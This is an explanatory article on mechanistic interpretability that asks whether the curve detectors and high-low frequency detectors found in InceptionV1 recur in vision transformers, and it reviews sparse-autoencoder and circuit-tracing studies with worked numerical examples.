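# Do the features and circuits found in InceptionV1 reappear in vision transformers?

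## InceptionV1, vision transformers and the claim of universality

Universality is the conjecture that neural networks built and trained separately develop the same internal parts. It took its current form in work on image classifiers, which take the pixels of a picture and return a score for each category on a fixed list. A classifier has a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those in the layer below. Training on labelled examples, rather than a programmer, sets the weights that govern these computations, so nobody knows in advance what the numbers in the middle layers represent.

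In 2020 and 2021 the Circuits researchers, a group centred on OpenAI, studied the image classifier InceptionV1 nearly neuron by neuron. They reported that some neurons respond to curves, that others respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other, and that related neurons tend to collect in one branch of the network. In a convolutional version of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, they and their colleagues found neurons that respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and written words. None of these four findings came from a vision transformer, a type of model that processes images quite differently and came into wide use soon afterwards.

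### The three claims of "Zoom In"

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, an essay for the online journal Distill, made three claims about neural networks in general:

1. Features are the basic units of a network, and they correspond to directions.
2. Weights connect features to one another, and the connected features form circuits.
3. "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

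A direction is a weighted sum of the activations in a layer, which are the numbers its neurons produce for a given image. An example is 0.6 times one neuron's activation plus 0.8 times another's. A single neuron is the simplest direction, with a weight of one on itself and zero on the rest, and most of the features in the essay are single neurons. In one example of a circuit, a neuron in the later part of InceptionV1 that responds to cars has positive weights from window features at the top of its field of view and from wheel features at the bottom. These weights show how the network assembles a car from parts.

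Universality is the third claim Olah and colleagues made. They called all three claims "deliberately speculative" and compared them to the three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann published in 1839, two of which survive in modern biology while the third turned out to be badly wrong. They described their evidence for universality as "anecdotal". They had seen a couple of low-level features, including curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, in the well-known image classifiers AlexNet, VGG19, InceptionV1, InceptionV3 and residual networks (ResNets). They had also seen such features in models trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes, instead of ImageNet, the usual collection of photographs of objects and animals.

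They also described what better evidence would look like. Earlier work had found that neurons in separately trained networks often have correlated activations, but detectors for different features, such as fur texture and a dog's body, would correlate too. A proper test would first characterize a feature closely, then show that this feature, and not just a correlate of it, forms in many models, and finally that the same pattern of weights builds it each time.

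Much of research strategy depends on the answer. If universality holds in a strong form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and reuse it on every new model. If it mostly fails, they would have to pick a few important models and study each from scratch.

### Convolution and the layout of InceptionV1

A convolutional layer holds a set of small filters, each a grid of weights. The layer lays the grid over one small area of its input, multiplies each value by the weight on top of it, adds up the products, then shifts the grid and repeats until it has covered the whole input. This gives one number per position. The Circuits researchers call the filter and its map of outputs, taken together, a neuron.

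This design makes two assumptions before any training. The first is locality, meaning that the output at a position depends only on nearby inputs. The second is weight sharing, meaning that the same filter applies everywhere, so a filter that responds to a shape in the top left corner also responds to it at the bottom right.

Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) introduced InceptionV1, under the name GoogLeNet, in *Going deeper with convolutions*. It sorts images of 224 by 224 pixels into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, and it won the classification task of the 2014 ImageNet challenge. The network starts with three ordinary convolutional layers, called conv2d0, conv2d1 and conv2d2 in the interpretability literature, followed by nine "Inception modules". *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, another Distill article on the same network, gives the names that later work uses for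 these modules: mixed3a, mixed3b, mixed4a and so on up to mixed5b, or 3a, 3b, 4a for short.

Each module splits its input into four parallel branches. The first applies 1 by 1 filters, which combine the channels at a single position. The second applies 3 by 3 filters and the third 5 by 5 filters, both after a 1 by 1 step that reduces the number of channels to save computation. The fourth takes the maximum over each 3 by 3 area and then applies 1 by 1 filters. Padding keeps the height and width the same in all four branches (*Dive into Deep Learning*, 2021), so the module can stack their outputs as channels. The stack has 64 + 128 + 32 + 32 = 256 channels in mixed3a and 128 + 192 + 96 + 64 = 480 in mixed3b. No branch receives input from another branch in the same module, so their outputs are first combined in the next module.

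The 5 by 5 branch of mixed3b first reduces its 256 input channels to 32, so each 5 by 5 filter has 5 × 5 × 32 = 800 weights. Weight sharing lets the filter use the same 800 weights at all 28 × 28 = 784 positions of the map. Without weight sharing, a layer would need 800 × 784 = 627,200 weights to do the work of this one filter.

Szegedy and colleagues designed the branches to process an image at several scales at once with a fixed amount of computation. They wrote that they chose filter sizes of 1, 3 and 5 more for convenience than out of necessity.

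### How a vision transformer processes an image

The transformer comes from language processing, where it operates on a sequence of word-like units called tokens. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied it to images with as few changes as possible. Their vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. An image of H by W pixels, cut into patches P pixels on a side, gives N = HW/P² tokens, so a 224 by 224 image with 16-pixel patches gives 14 × 14 = 196.

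A patch of 16 by 16 pixels in three colours is a list of 768 numbers. One learned matrix, the same for all patches, turns that list into a vector called the patch embedding. The model then adds a position embedding, a learned vector that differs from one patch location to the next, because otherwise the network would have no information about where a patch came from. The model also puts an extra token at the front, the class token, which brings the total to 197 tokens. The final state of the class token serves as the summary of the image for classification.

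The tokens then pass through a series of blocks, 12 of them in the ViT-Base model, each with an attention layer and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. With z for the token vectors and LN for a normalization step, a block computes

z′ = Attention(LN(z)) + z

z_new = MLP(LN(z′)) + z′

Attention is the only step that moves information between tokens. An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel (12 in ViT-Base). Each head computes three shorter vectors from every token, a query **q**, a key **k** and a value **v**. For each token, the head applies a softmax to **q**·**k**/√D_h, where **q** is that token's query, **k** ranges over the keys of all tokens and D_h is the length of these vectors. This gives weights that sum to one, and the head's output for the token is the weighted sum of the values. An attention head computes its 197 by 197 weights afresh for each image,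 whereas the weights in a convolution are fixed after training and depend only on the offset between two positions.

The MLP layer handles each token separately. In ViT-Base it expands the token's 768 numbers to 3,072 hidden units, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back down to 768. People call these hidden units the neurons of a ViT, and ViT-Base has 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 of them across its 12 MLP layers.

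Both equations end by adding the input back in, so every token has a running vector, called the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. The term comes from research on transformer language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) applied the circuits approach to these models, and Chris Olah, the lead author of "Zoom In", was a coauthor. InceptionV1 has no residual stream, because each module's output replaces that of the module before.

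### Which assumptions differ

| | InceptionV1 | ViT with 16-pixel patches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Locality | A filter covers at most 7 by 7 positions of its input | A head can draw on every token from the first block on |
| Weight sharing | Every filter applies at every position | Patch embedding and MLP treat every token alike, but position embeddings tell locations apart |
| Grid | Overlapping windows; the first layer moves 2 pixels at a time | Squares that do not overlap, with edges fixed in advance |
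| Parallel paths | Four branches with set filter sizes | No convolutional branches; several heads in each attention layer |

The patch grid affects how a ViT detects shapes. The curve detectors in mixed3b respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Within a single 16-pixel patch, such a curve bends away from a straight line by only about half a pixel, so a ViT more or less has to combine several patches to tell it from an edge. A shape's position relative to the grid can also matter. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), a large study of features in ViTs, describes a first-layer feature that responds to L-shaped corners only when they line up with the grid, and not when they fall across several patches. A convolutional filter that moves in small steps has no comparable limitation. The same study found features that are active only in particular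 rows, columns or patches, whatever the image shows, and attributes them to the position embeddings.

A ViT can still learn through training some of the locality that its architecture leaves out. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image each attention head reaches on average. In the lowest layers, some heads attended to most of the image, while others attended only over short distances. The short-range heads were less pronounced in hybrid models that ran a ResNet before the transformer, so the researchers suggested that these heads may do the job of early convolutional layers.

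Vision transformers (ViTs) seem to need a lot of images to match ResNets. When trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images without strong regularization, they were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of similar size. They matched or overtook the ResNets after pre-training on 14 million to 300 million images. This makes it harder to compare architectures, because a ViT trained on a much larger collection differs from InceptionV1 in its training images as well as its design.

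### What the convolutional evidence could not separate

Every network that Olah and colleagues listed was a convolutional network trained to classify photographs. At least two explanations could account for the curve detectors found in all of them. Photographs are full of curved outlines, so perhaps any system that learns to recognize objects develops curve detectors. Or the detectors may result from the convolutional architecture, if small shared filters make it easy to piece a curve together from short edges. The models trained on Places365 make it unlikely that the features come from some peculiarity of ImageNet, such as its many breeds of dog, but those models were convolutional too.

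Training a ViT on the same images and labels as InceptionV1 changes only the architecture. If a feature recurs in the ViT, convolution is much less likely to explain it. That explanation is still possible because the patch embedding is itself a convolution, with 16-pixel filters that move 16 pixels at a time. A failure to find the feature is harder to interpret. The ViT might lack it, or might represent it as a direction that doesn't align with any single neuron, which a search through the neurons would miss.

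### Sparse autoencoders and the three kinds of ViT

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1's mixed4e responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. ViT neurons are worse in this respect, according to *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, and so most recent work on ViTs looks for features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions out of a large learned set. In the TopK version, the SAE takes an activation vector x with d entries and computes

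z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The vector z has f entries, one for each feature, and f is normally larger than d. W_enc and W_dec are learned matrices, and b_pre is a learned offset. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. Training minimizes the error x − x̂.

A toy example shows the purpose of a TopK SAE. It has two neurons, three features, k = 1 and an offset of zero. The feature directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), which serve for both encoding and decoding. The input (3, 4) gives scores of 3, 4 and 5. TopK keeps only the 5, and 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), so one feature reconstructs the input perfectly. The input (3, 0) gives scores of 3, 0 and 1.8, and the first feature alone reconstructs it. The first neuron's activation is 3 in both cases, although the two inputs contain different features, so the neuron is polysemantic and the SAE's features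 are not. The SAE reconstructs the input (2, 4) only approximately. The third feature has the highest score, 4.4, which gives a reconstruction of (2.64, 3.52) and an error of (−0.64, 0.48).

Real SAEs leave errors too. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* accepted an SAE only if it left less than 15 percent of the variance in the activations unexplained, but such an SAE could still miss a weak or rare feature. SAEs also work on convolutional networks. Gorton (2024) applied them to the early layers of InceptionV1, and Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, to the branches of mixed4a to mixed4e.

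Three kinds of ViT appear often in this research. The supervised ViT learns from images with category labels, as InceptionV1 did. CLIP learns to match images with their captions, and its image encoder comes in ResNet and ViT versions. DINOv2 learns from images alone, by producing matching outputs for different views of the same picture.

### Four levels at which a finding can recur

"The same feature" can mean more or less. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that their curve detectors really detect curves, and these sort naturally into four levels:

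- **Response.** A unit or direction responds to the same property of the image. The evidence comes from images optimized to activate it, from the photographs that activate it most, and from synthetic images that vary one property at a time.
- **Family.** The whole set of related units is there. For curve detectors this means that as a curve rotates, one detector fades out while the next comes on, until the set has covered all 360 degrees.
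- **Circuit.** Earlier features build the unit in the same way. In InceptionV1 the researchers read a method of detecting curves off the weights, then set weights by hand according to that method and got units that behaved much like the originals.
- **Use.** Later layers draw on the unit for the same purposes, as InceptionV1's circle and spiral detectors draw on its curve detectors.

A finding can recur at one level but not at the next. A ViT might contain a direction for curves that open upward but none for the other orientations, or it might contain the full family but compute it in a quite different way.

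A 5 by 5 grid of weights in InceptionV1 has no direct counterpart in a ViT's attention layer, so at most the two models can share an algorithm, such as building a curve from edges that run along it. Some tools cannot test even that. The residual replacement model, the method that gives the 2025 study its title, links SAE features in neighbouring layers by estimating how much each affects the next, but it first averages every feature over all the tokens. It can therefore show that edge features feed a curve feature, but not where in the image the edges were, and that arrangement is most of a curve detector's algorithm.

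The 2020 evidence from convolutional networks also reached only the lower part of this list. "Zoom In" showed similar-looking detectors from four networks side by side but did not compare the weights behind them. Even among convolutional networks, the claim that circuits recur, as opposed to features, was still untested.

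## Curve detectors

A curve detector is a neuron or direction that responds to a curved line or edge facing a particular way. The Circuits researchers studied curves more closely than any other feature, partly to convince skeptics. Almost everyone accepted that networks detect straight edges, but many doubted that single neurons detect anything meaningful beyond that. A curve is only slightly more complex than an edge. It is also easy to draw on a computer with an exact radius and angle, so anyone could check whether a neuron responds to it.

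They mainly studied ten neurons in InceptionV1's mixed3b layer, especially neuron 379, which they call 3b:379. The work took months, although they had expected it to take a week.

### The evidence on neuron 3b:379

Feature visualization adjusts the pixels of an image step by step to make one neuron's activation as high as possible. For the curve neurons, it always produced curves, even with an added term that rewards variety among the images. This is good evidence that curves cause the activation, because only things that raise the activation end up in such an image. It is weaker evidence about moderate activations, where a neuron might respond to something else.

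They therefore looked at ImageNet photographs too, where 3b:379 is active in about 11 percent of cases. The strongest activations came from curves much like the optimized ones, and weaker activations came from curves that were too flat or slightly turned. Activations near zero came mostly from straight lines. The researchers also examined the neuron's values before the network replaces negative ones with zero. The most negative values came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's preferred direction.

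Many of the photographs that activate 3b:379 most strongly show clocks, but the researchers found that the neuron was responding to the curves in them rather than to clocks as such. They multiplied the activation of each neuron in the layer below by its weight, which gives the amount that it adds to or subtracts from 3b:379. They then drew the image features that these contributions represent, which showed that the curves were responsible.

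One of the researchers also sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images, and curves facing the wrong way. He had sampled a fixed number of images from each range of activation, and he sorted them without seeing the activations. The groups separated cleanly by activation. He had placed some images that activated the neuron outside the first two groups, but many of these turned out to contain faint curves he had missed.

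High activations are rare, so a simple count of images would consist almost entirely of cases where the neuron is inactive or barely active. The researchers instead weighted each activation by its size, so an activation of 500 that occurs once in a thousand images counts as much as an activation of 5 that occurs once in ten. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves made up 55 percent of the neuron's expected activation. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that activate the neuron by accident. The missed curves give this explanation some support, but 45 percent is a large share to attribute to errors and noise.

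Computer-drawn curves gave a cleaner test because the researchers could vary one property at a time. The best drawings produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the neuron's average on photographs. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. The neurons also tolerated a wide range of radii and responded partially to straight edges at a matching angle, which are in effect curves with an infinite radius. They responded less to sharp corners than to curves, and the response grew as the researchers rounded the corners. However, some barely visible changes in angle or radius moved the activation by several standard deviations, which is a sign of fragility.

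### A family that covers the circle

The researchers also rotated photographs that activate one of the ten neurons, and confirmed that the family covers every orientation. A radial tuning curve shows this by plotting the orientation of the curve in the photograph as the angle and the activation as the distance from the centre. Each neuron appears as a petal.

The petals in mixed3b leave two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. Neurons that respond to curves in two different orientations partly fill these gaps. Gorton later found more curve features in the gaps by training SAEs on the layer (*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, 2024).

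InceptionV1 has curve neurons in four consecutive layers. Those in conv2d2 and mixed3a respond most strongly to curves in one orientation and weakly to curves facing the opposite way. These weak responses, called echoes, are gone by mixed3b. The neurons in mixed4a are closer to object detectors. For example, 4a:406 looks like a detector for upward-facing curves, but the photographs that activate it show the tops of cups and pans at an angle.

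### The circuit from edges to curves

A 5 by 5 grid of weights connects each early curve detector in mixed3a to each full curve detector in mixed3b. Olah and colleagues found that when the two detectors have similar orientations, the positive weights lie along the curve that the later neuron detects. The later neuron therefore adds up evidence for small pieces of curve, each running in roughly the right direction, at each point along the larger one. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path. If one curve detector's orientation is rotated relative to another's, its pattern of weights is rotated by the same angle. The grids are slightly simplified because Olah and colleagues multiplied two layers of weights together and ignored a nonlinear step between them.

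*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) traces the curve detectors in mixed3b back to small edge filters near the input. These filters combine into detectors for rough lines, which combine into detectors for proper lines and early curves, which in turn combine into the mixed3b curve detectors. At each stage, a detector has positive weights from earlier detectors that run along the shape it responds to.

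Their hand-built version of this circuit has around 50,000 weights, which they set without copying those of InceptionV1. Its neurons had approximately the same responses as those in InceptionV1 to drawn curves over a range of radii and orientations. It does not handle variations in colour and texture as InceptionV1 does, but it would probably not have worked at all if the description of the circuit had left out an essential step. Few claims about the inside of a neural network have passed a test this demanding, and it sets a high standard for reports of the same circuit in other architectures.

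### The search for curve features in ViTs

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* seems to be the only study that has looked directly for curve detectors in ViTs. The researchers trained SAEs on the residual streams of Base-size versions of a supervised ViT, a CLIP ViT and DINOv2, using ImageNet images. They chose SAE features over neurons, and people found the features easier to interpret in a blind rating.

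The researchers then described by hand a sample of 200 features from each layer of each model, about 6,600 in all. Feature numbers in layer 3 of the supervised ViT go up to at least 1,438, so the sample covered less than a seventh of that layer's features.

The annotations do not show how many of the 6,600 features are curve detectors. The researchers sorted the features into categories such as colour, texture and object, and their "line" category covers any "linear or curvilinear structure" within a patch, so a detector for straight horizontal lines and a detector for arches would both count as lines. The study reports that the mix of categories was similar in the three models.

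For the supervised ViT, the researchers also made radial tuning curves, following the method used on InceptionV1. Each curve feature in the second layer responded to curves at a specific angle, and together the features covered all angles. The InceptionV1 finding recurs in the features' responses, and probably also in the family they form.

However, the test was easier to pass than the original one. The researchers filled every patch of an image with a curve at a given angle and varied the curvature between images. They took the feature's highest activation over all the patches in an image, and then the highest over all images with the same angle. A feature that responds to only one curvature, in only one part of the image, can therefore have the same tuning curve as a feature that responds to every curvature everywhere. The researchers also tested only curves, so they did not measure how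 strongly the same features respond to straight lines or corners. Those comparisons were an important part of the case for 3b:379.

The two tests also used curves of very different sizes. A curve with the 60-pixel radius that suits the mixed3b neurons is almost straight within one 16-pixel patch. A curve that bends by 4 pixels within the patch has a radius of only 10 pixels. The ViT's features may therefore be closer to InceptionV1's early detectors for small curves than to 3b:379.

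### How the study estimates connections

In InceptionV1, researchers can look up the weight between two neurons in neighbouring layers. The features of two neighbouring SAEs have no such weight between them, because a whole transformer block lies in between. The residual replacement model therefore estimates how much an earlier feature u affects some quantity m by way of a later feature d:

I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u) × (u − u′)

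For a single image, the estimate goes as follows:

1. The researchers choose m. To explain a classification, they use the score of the correct class minus the average score of all classes. To explain a curve feature, they use the activation of that feature.
2. They run the image through the network and record the activations of all features.
3. They subtract u′, the median activation of the earlier feature over the whole dataset, from its activation u on this image.
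4. They compute ∂d/∂u, the rate at which the later feature changes with the earlier one, by working backwards through the block.
5. They compute ∂m/∂d, the rate at which m changes with the later feature, in the same way.
6. They multiply the three numbers.

Suppose u is 5, its median is 1, ∂d/∂u is 0.5 and ∂m/∂d is 0.2. The estimate is then 0.2 × 0.5 × (5 − 1) = 0.4, which means m would fall by about 0.4 if u dropped to its median and affected m only through d.

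The gradient method is exact only if the relationships are linear. If d equals u − 3 when that is positive and zero otherwise, then lowering u from 5 to 1 reduces d from 2 to 0. The slope at u = 5 is 1, so the gradient method predicts a fall of 4 instead of 2. Researchers accept errors like this because changing each feature in turn and rerunning the network takes far longer.

An image also has many tokens, and a feature in one token can affect features in any other. With 197 tokens, there are 197² = 38,809 token pairs for every pair of features. The study uses only the sum over these pairs, so it multiplies each token's copy of d by its own effect on m, adds up the products, and computes the gradient of the total in one go. This is about 200 times faster, but it discards the information about which token affected which.

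Gradients in ViTs are also noisy, so the researchers adapted LibraGrad, which removes or rescales some of the gradient paths through attention and normalization steps. They then built the circuit starting from the last layer, where they kept the k most important features. In the layer before, they kept the k features with the strongest total connection to those, and so on down to the lowest layer.

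### A curve circuit in a ViT

The main example in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* is L3#801, feature 801 in layer 3 of the supervised ViT, which responds to the upper half of a curve. Its circuit begins in layer 0 with features for colour contrasts. These feed L1#299, a line detector, which feeds L2#579, a curve detector. Curve and line detectors in layer 2 then combine to produce L3#801. The researchers call this "mechanistically similar" to the circuits in InceptionV1. The appendix adds one curve circuit for DINOv2, ending in L3#87, and one for CLIP, ending in L3#141. In both, lines at different angles combine into curves.

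The table shows what the study reports for each model. The last two rows concern circuits for image classes.

| | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch size | 16 pixels | 14 pixels | 16 pixels |
| Radial tuning curves for curve features | Second layer | None reported | None reported |
| Curve circuits shown | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Faithfulness of class circuits | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
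| Causality of class circuits | 54.5% | 54.8% | 53.8% |

The 94.1 percent is the average faithfulness of class circuits of different sizes, which the researchers measured on 1,500 ImageNet images. Faithfulness is the share of the correct class's score that remains when the network keeps only the features in the circuit. Class circuits could do very well on this measure even if the account of L3#801 were wrong, so the 94.1 percent is not a score for the curve circuit.

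The causality score is more relevant to whether the connections are real. The researchers measured it by removing the circuit's features in one layer and recording how far the activations of its features in later layers fell. The average fall was 54.5 percent in the supervised ViT, against 35.6 percent for randomly chosen features. So the connections in these circuits seem to have some real influence, though less than the faithfulness scores might suggest. These were also class circuits, and the study gives no comparable measurement for the curve circuits, such as the fall in L2#579's activation after L1#299 is removed.

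The chain from contrast to line to curve is perhaps not very surprising. Most features in the early layers of a ViT respond to simple properties such as colours and lines, and any image that contains a curve will activate some of the line features. A method that ranks earlier features by their estimated influence will therefore probably trace a curve feature back to line features in many different networks. The curve feature could still have depended mainly on textures or on position in the image. But the finding that curves depend on lines is much less specific than the algorithm in InceptionV1.

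### Curves longer than one patch

A ViT can detect a tight curve inside one patch without using attention. The patch embedding contains information about every pixel in the patch, and the MLP layers can combine that information within the token. The ViT's second-layer curve features may work this way, because each curve in the tuning test fitted inside a patch. If so, their circuit need not resemble the one in InceptionV1, which combines evidence from several positions. The tuning test can't show whether the features use attention, because every neighbouring patch also contained a curve and could have contributed through it.

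Detecting a larger curve requires several tokens. For example, an arch might cross three neighbouring patches, with a rising line in the left patch, a level line in the middle and a falling line in the right. If each token has a feature for the direction of its own line, with an activation of 1, one attention head could copy the rising-line feature from the left patch into the middle token, and another could copy the falling-line feature from the right patch. A hidden unit in the MLP layer could then add the three activations, subtract 2 and set negative results to zero. The arch gives 3 − 2 = 1. In a bowl, the left line falls and the right line rises, so neither head has its feature to copy. The sum is then 1 − 2, which the unit sets to zero. A straight line also gives zero.

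This design works only if the heads can distinguish left from right, which the position embeddings make possible. If a single head averaged over all three patches, the middle token would receive one rising line, one level line and one falling line for both the arch and the bowl. The residual replacement model also doesn't distinguish the positions of these lines, so it could show identical line features feeding an arch detector and a bowl detector, even if the network computed the two quite differently.

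The patch grid makes real curves harder. Take an arch with a radius of 60 pixels, and start at its highest point:

| Distance to the left | Drop in height | Slope of the line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 pixels (1 patch) | 2 pixels | 15° |
| 32 pixels (2 patches) | 9 pixels | 32° |
| 48 pixels (3 patches) | 24 pixels | 53° |

Which tokens contain the arch depends on how it lines up with the patch grid. If its top runs through the middle of a patch, the line has dropped into the row below by the time it is two patches away, but if the top runs close to the patch's upper edge, the line is still in the same row at that point. A quarter of the full circle passes through roughly seven to nine patches, and a head that always copied from one fixed neighbour would often miss the curve. The ViT would need heads that attend to several nearby patches, or different features for different alignments. InceptionV1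 has less of a problem because positions in mixed3b are only 8 pixels apart and the same 5 by 5 filter applies at all of them.

There are hints that ViTs build large round shapes differently. In the study's circuit for a photograph of a tennis ball, CLIP has layer 4 features for the ball's two sides and lower edge, and these lead to a feature for round objects in layer 5. In the supervised ViT, features for round shapes appear by layer 6 in the circuit for a Granny Smith apple. Smaller curves have a different use in that model's circuit for a street sign, where features for diagonal lines lead to a feature for combinations of curves, and features for letters and numerals follow from layer 3 onwards.

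These are the researchers' interpretations of single images, but they fit the guess that a ViT detects tight curves early, within patches, and later assembles large outlines from the sides of objects. If so, 3b:379 would have no close counterpart. To test this, researchers could draw one curve with a 60-pixel radius on a blank background, shift it across the patch grid a few pixels at a time, and then block attention between neighbouring patches to see whether the activation of the curve features falls.

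### Separate detectors or one continuous curve feature

More recent work on InceptionV1 complicates the question of what to look for in a ViT. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structuring Sparsity* that the ten neurons and Gorton's additional features are all partial views of a single object. Their method resembles an SAE, but it learns blocks of several directions instead of single directions. It keeps the k blocks with the longest activation vectors and lets every direction within those blocks vary freely. The vector's length indicates how strongly a feature is present, and its position within the block indicates which version of the feature it is.

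When this method was applied to InceptionV1, one block was active for curves at every orientation. As a drawn curve was rotated through 360 degrees, the block's output moved around a closed loop. This loop was named the curve manifold, where a manifold is a continuous shape within the space of activations.

They then broke the loop down into waves that repeat once, twice, three times and so on per full turn. The first wave accounted for 59 percent of the variance, the second for 18 percent and the third for 12 percent. The first wave distinguishes all directions, while the second has the same value for a curve and for that curve turned by 180 degrees. Fel and colleagues use the second wave to explain why some of InceptionV1's curve neurons respond similarly to opposite orientations.

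A mixture of the two waves would also produce echoes. For example, if a neuron's response to a curve at angle θ is 0.5 cos θ + cos 2θ, with negative values set to zero, the response is 1.5 at 0 degrees, zero at 90 degrees and 0.5 at 180 degrees. This gives a large petal with a small one opposite.

If this account is right, the number of curve detectors in a layer means little. An SAE with eight features for the loop will divide it into eight parts, and a larger SAE might divide it into twelve, though the network's representation is the same in both cases. Nobody has counted the curve features in ViTs, but it would be more useful to check whether a ViT has the same loop, with similar proportions of the three waves.

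Fel and colleagues also applied their method to DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, mostly in its final layer. They described manifolds for lighting and shadows there, and found that a typical feature occupies two to four dimensions. The curve features in ViTs could plausibly also be parts of a continuous manifold. But the evidence for a curve manifold comes only from InceptionV1, and the early layers of a ViT would be the natural place to look for one.

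### Tests of lines and contours

Two further studies test abilities close to curve detection. *IRIS* (2026) examines orientation selectivity in ViTs, the tendency of a unit to respond more to lines at one angle than at others. This corresponds to the line stage of the curve circuit. *IRIS* measures tuning curves at nine depths, from the first block to the last, for both the hidden units of the MLP layers and the individual coordinates of the residual stream. It could therefore show, without an SAE, whether single neurons in a ViT are tuned like the line neurons in InceptionV1. Orientation-tuned neurons would make a line-to-curve circuit more plausible in a ViT, but would not establish that the ViT builds curve detectors from them.

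In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) tested how well models recognize objects from their outlines, but did not examine the models' internals. Contour integration is the ability to join separate pieces of an outline into one shape. The researchers broke the outlines of everyday objects into fragments and asked 50 people which of 12 categories each object belonged to. They gave the same images to 1,038 models, including 257 ViTs. Because most models had never seen such images, the researchers trained a simple classifier on each model's second-to-last layer, using 120 fragmented images.

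People still named half of the objects correctly with only 35 percent of the fragments left. Most models were barely above the chance level of 8 percent at that point, although a few did much better. OpenAI's GPT-4o came close to human performance without additional training. Like people, the models did better when the fragments were short lines that followed the outline than when they were dots, which suggests that they made some use of the direction of each fragment.

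Training set size predicted accuracy on fragmented objects far better than architecture type did, with a correlation of 0.81 across all the models. If joining line segments depended mainly on convolution, or mainly on attention, architecture should have made a larger difference. Lonnqvist and colleagues suggest that models may learn contour integration from large datasets. That is compatible with curve detectors in ViTs, but the test can't confirm them, because a model might recognize a fragmented pan from its overall layout without representing the curve of its rim.

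## High-low frequency detectors

A high-low frequency detector responds where fine texture meets coarse or blurred texture. Spatial frequency is the number of times a pattern of light and dark repeats over a given distance. In an image 224 pixels wide, stripes that repeat every 4 pixels have a frequency of 56 cycles per image, and stripes that repeat every 32 pixels have a frequency of 7. Most photographs mix many frequencies. Fur, gravel and small print have a lot of high frequencies, while clear skies and out-of-focus backgrounds have mostly low ones. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) includes a picture of a large letter T, a low-frequency pattern, made of small letters, which are a high-frequency pattern.

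High-low frequency detectors were more surprising than curve detectors, which neuroscientists had found in animals long before anyone looked for them in InceptionV1. Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) wrote in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* that they would not have predicted the detectors, and took them as a sign that the circuits approach can also handle features nobody had anticipated.

### Fifteen neurons in mixed3a

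Schubert and colleagues found fifteen of these neurons among the 256 channels of mixed3a. Feature visualization always produced a fine pattern on one side and a smooth one on the other, even when the optimization rewarded variety. The ImageNet photographs that activated the neurons most were more varied. Many showed a sharp, textured object in front of a blurred background, such as the latticework of a microphone or the feathers on a hummingbird's head. Others showed the brushed metal of an MP3 player next to its shiny screen, or the text of a watermark. Watermark text has no object boundary around it, so the neurons do not simply detect object boundaries.

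The researchers also drew images whose two halves contained patterns of different frequencies, varying the pattern's orientation and the ratio between the two frequencies. Like curve detectors, each neuron responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the fifteen covered all 360 degrees.

### How the weights produce the detectors

The weights from conv2d2 to mixed3a suggest that high-low frequency detectors get their preferred direction from how those weights arrange input neurons in space. The input neurons themselves respond to texture regardless of direction. Curve detectors, by contrast, get their orientation from line neurons that are already directional. For neuron 3a:110, most of the strong weights are either positive on the left and negative on the right, or the reverse. Schubert and colleagues found that all the detectors use the same two groups of conv2d2 neurons, one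 responding to fine textures and the other to coarse ones.

They checked this with non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of weights by a few simple patterns. For an earlier neuron c and a position p in the grid of weights, the approximation for one detector is

W(c, p) ≈ h(c) · s_h(p) + l(c) · s_l(p)

The lists h and l give the share of each earlier neuron in the two factors, and neither list may contain negative numbers. The spatial patterns s_h and s_l may contain both positive and negative numbers. A small example has four earlier neurons and only two positions:

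| Earlier neuron | Responds to | Weight on the left | Weight on the right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Fine texture | 2 | −2 |
| B | Fine texture | 1 | −1 |
| C | Coarse texture | −2 | 2 |
| D | Coarse texture | −1 | 1 |

The high-frequency factor is h = (2, 1, 0, 0), with the spatial pattern (1, −1). The low-frequency factor is l = (0, 0, 2, 1), with the pattern (−1, 1). Suppose each earlier neuron has an activation of 1 wherever its texture is present. Fine texture on the left and coarse texture on the right give 2 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 6. The reverse arrangement gives −6, which the network replaces with zero. Fine texture on both sides gives 3 − 3 = 0, so the detector doesn't respond to texture that is the same on both sides.

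If h and l could contain negative numbers, a single factor with the list (2, 1, −2, −1) would reproduce the whole table. Because they can't, the method splits any set of mirror-image weights like these into two groups, so the split alone would be weak evidence. The stronger evidence is that one group responds to high frequencies and the other to low ones. Schubert and colleagues tested this with drawn images that each contained only one frequency. Both factors responded to the pattern's frequency as expected, mostly regardless of its rotation.

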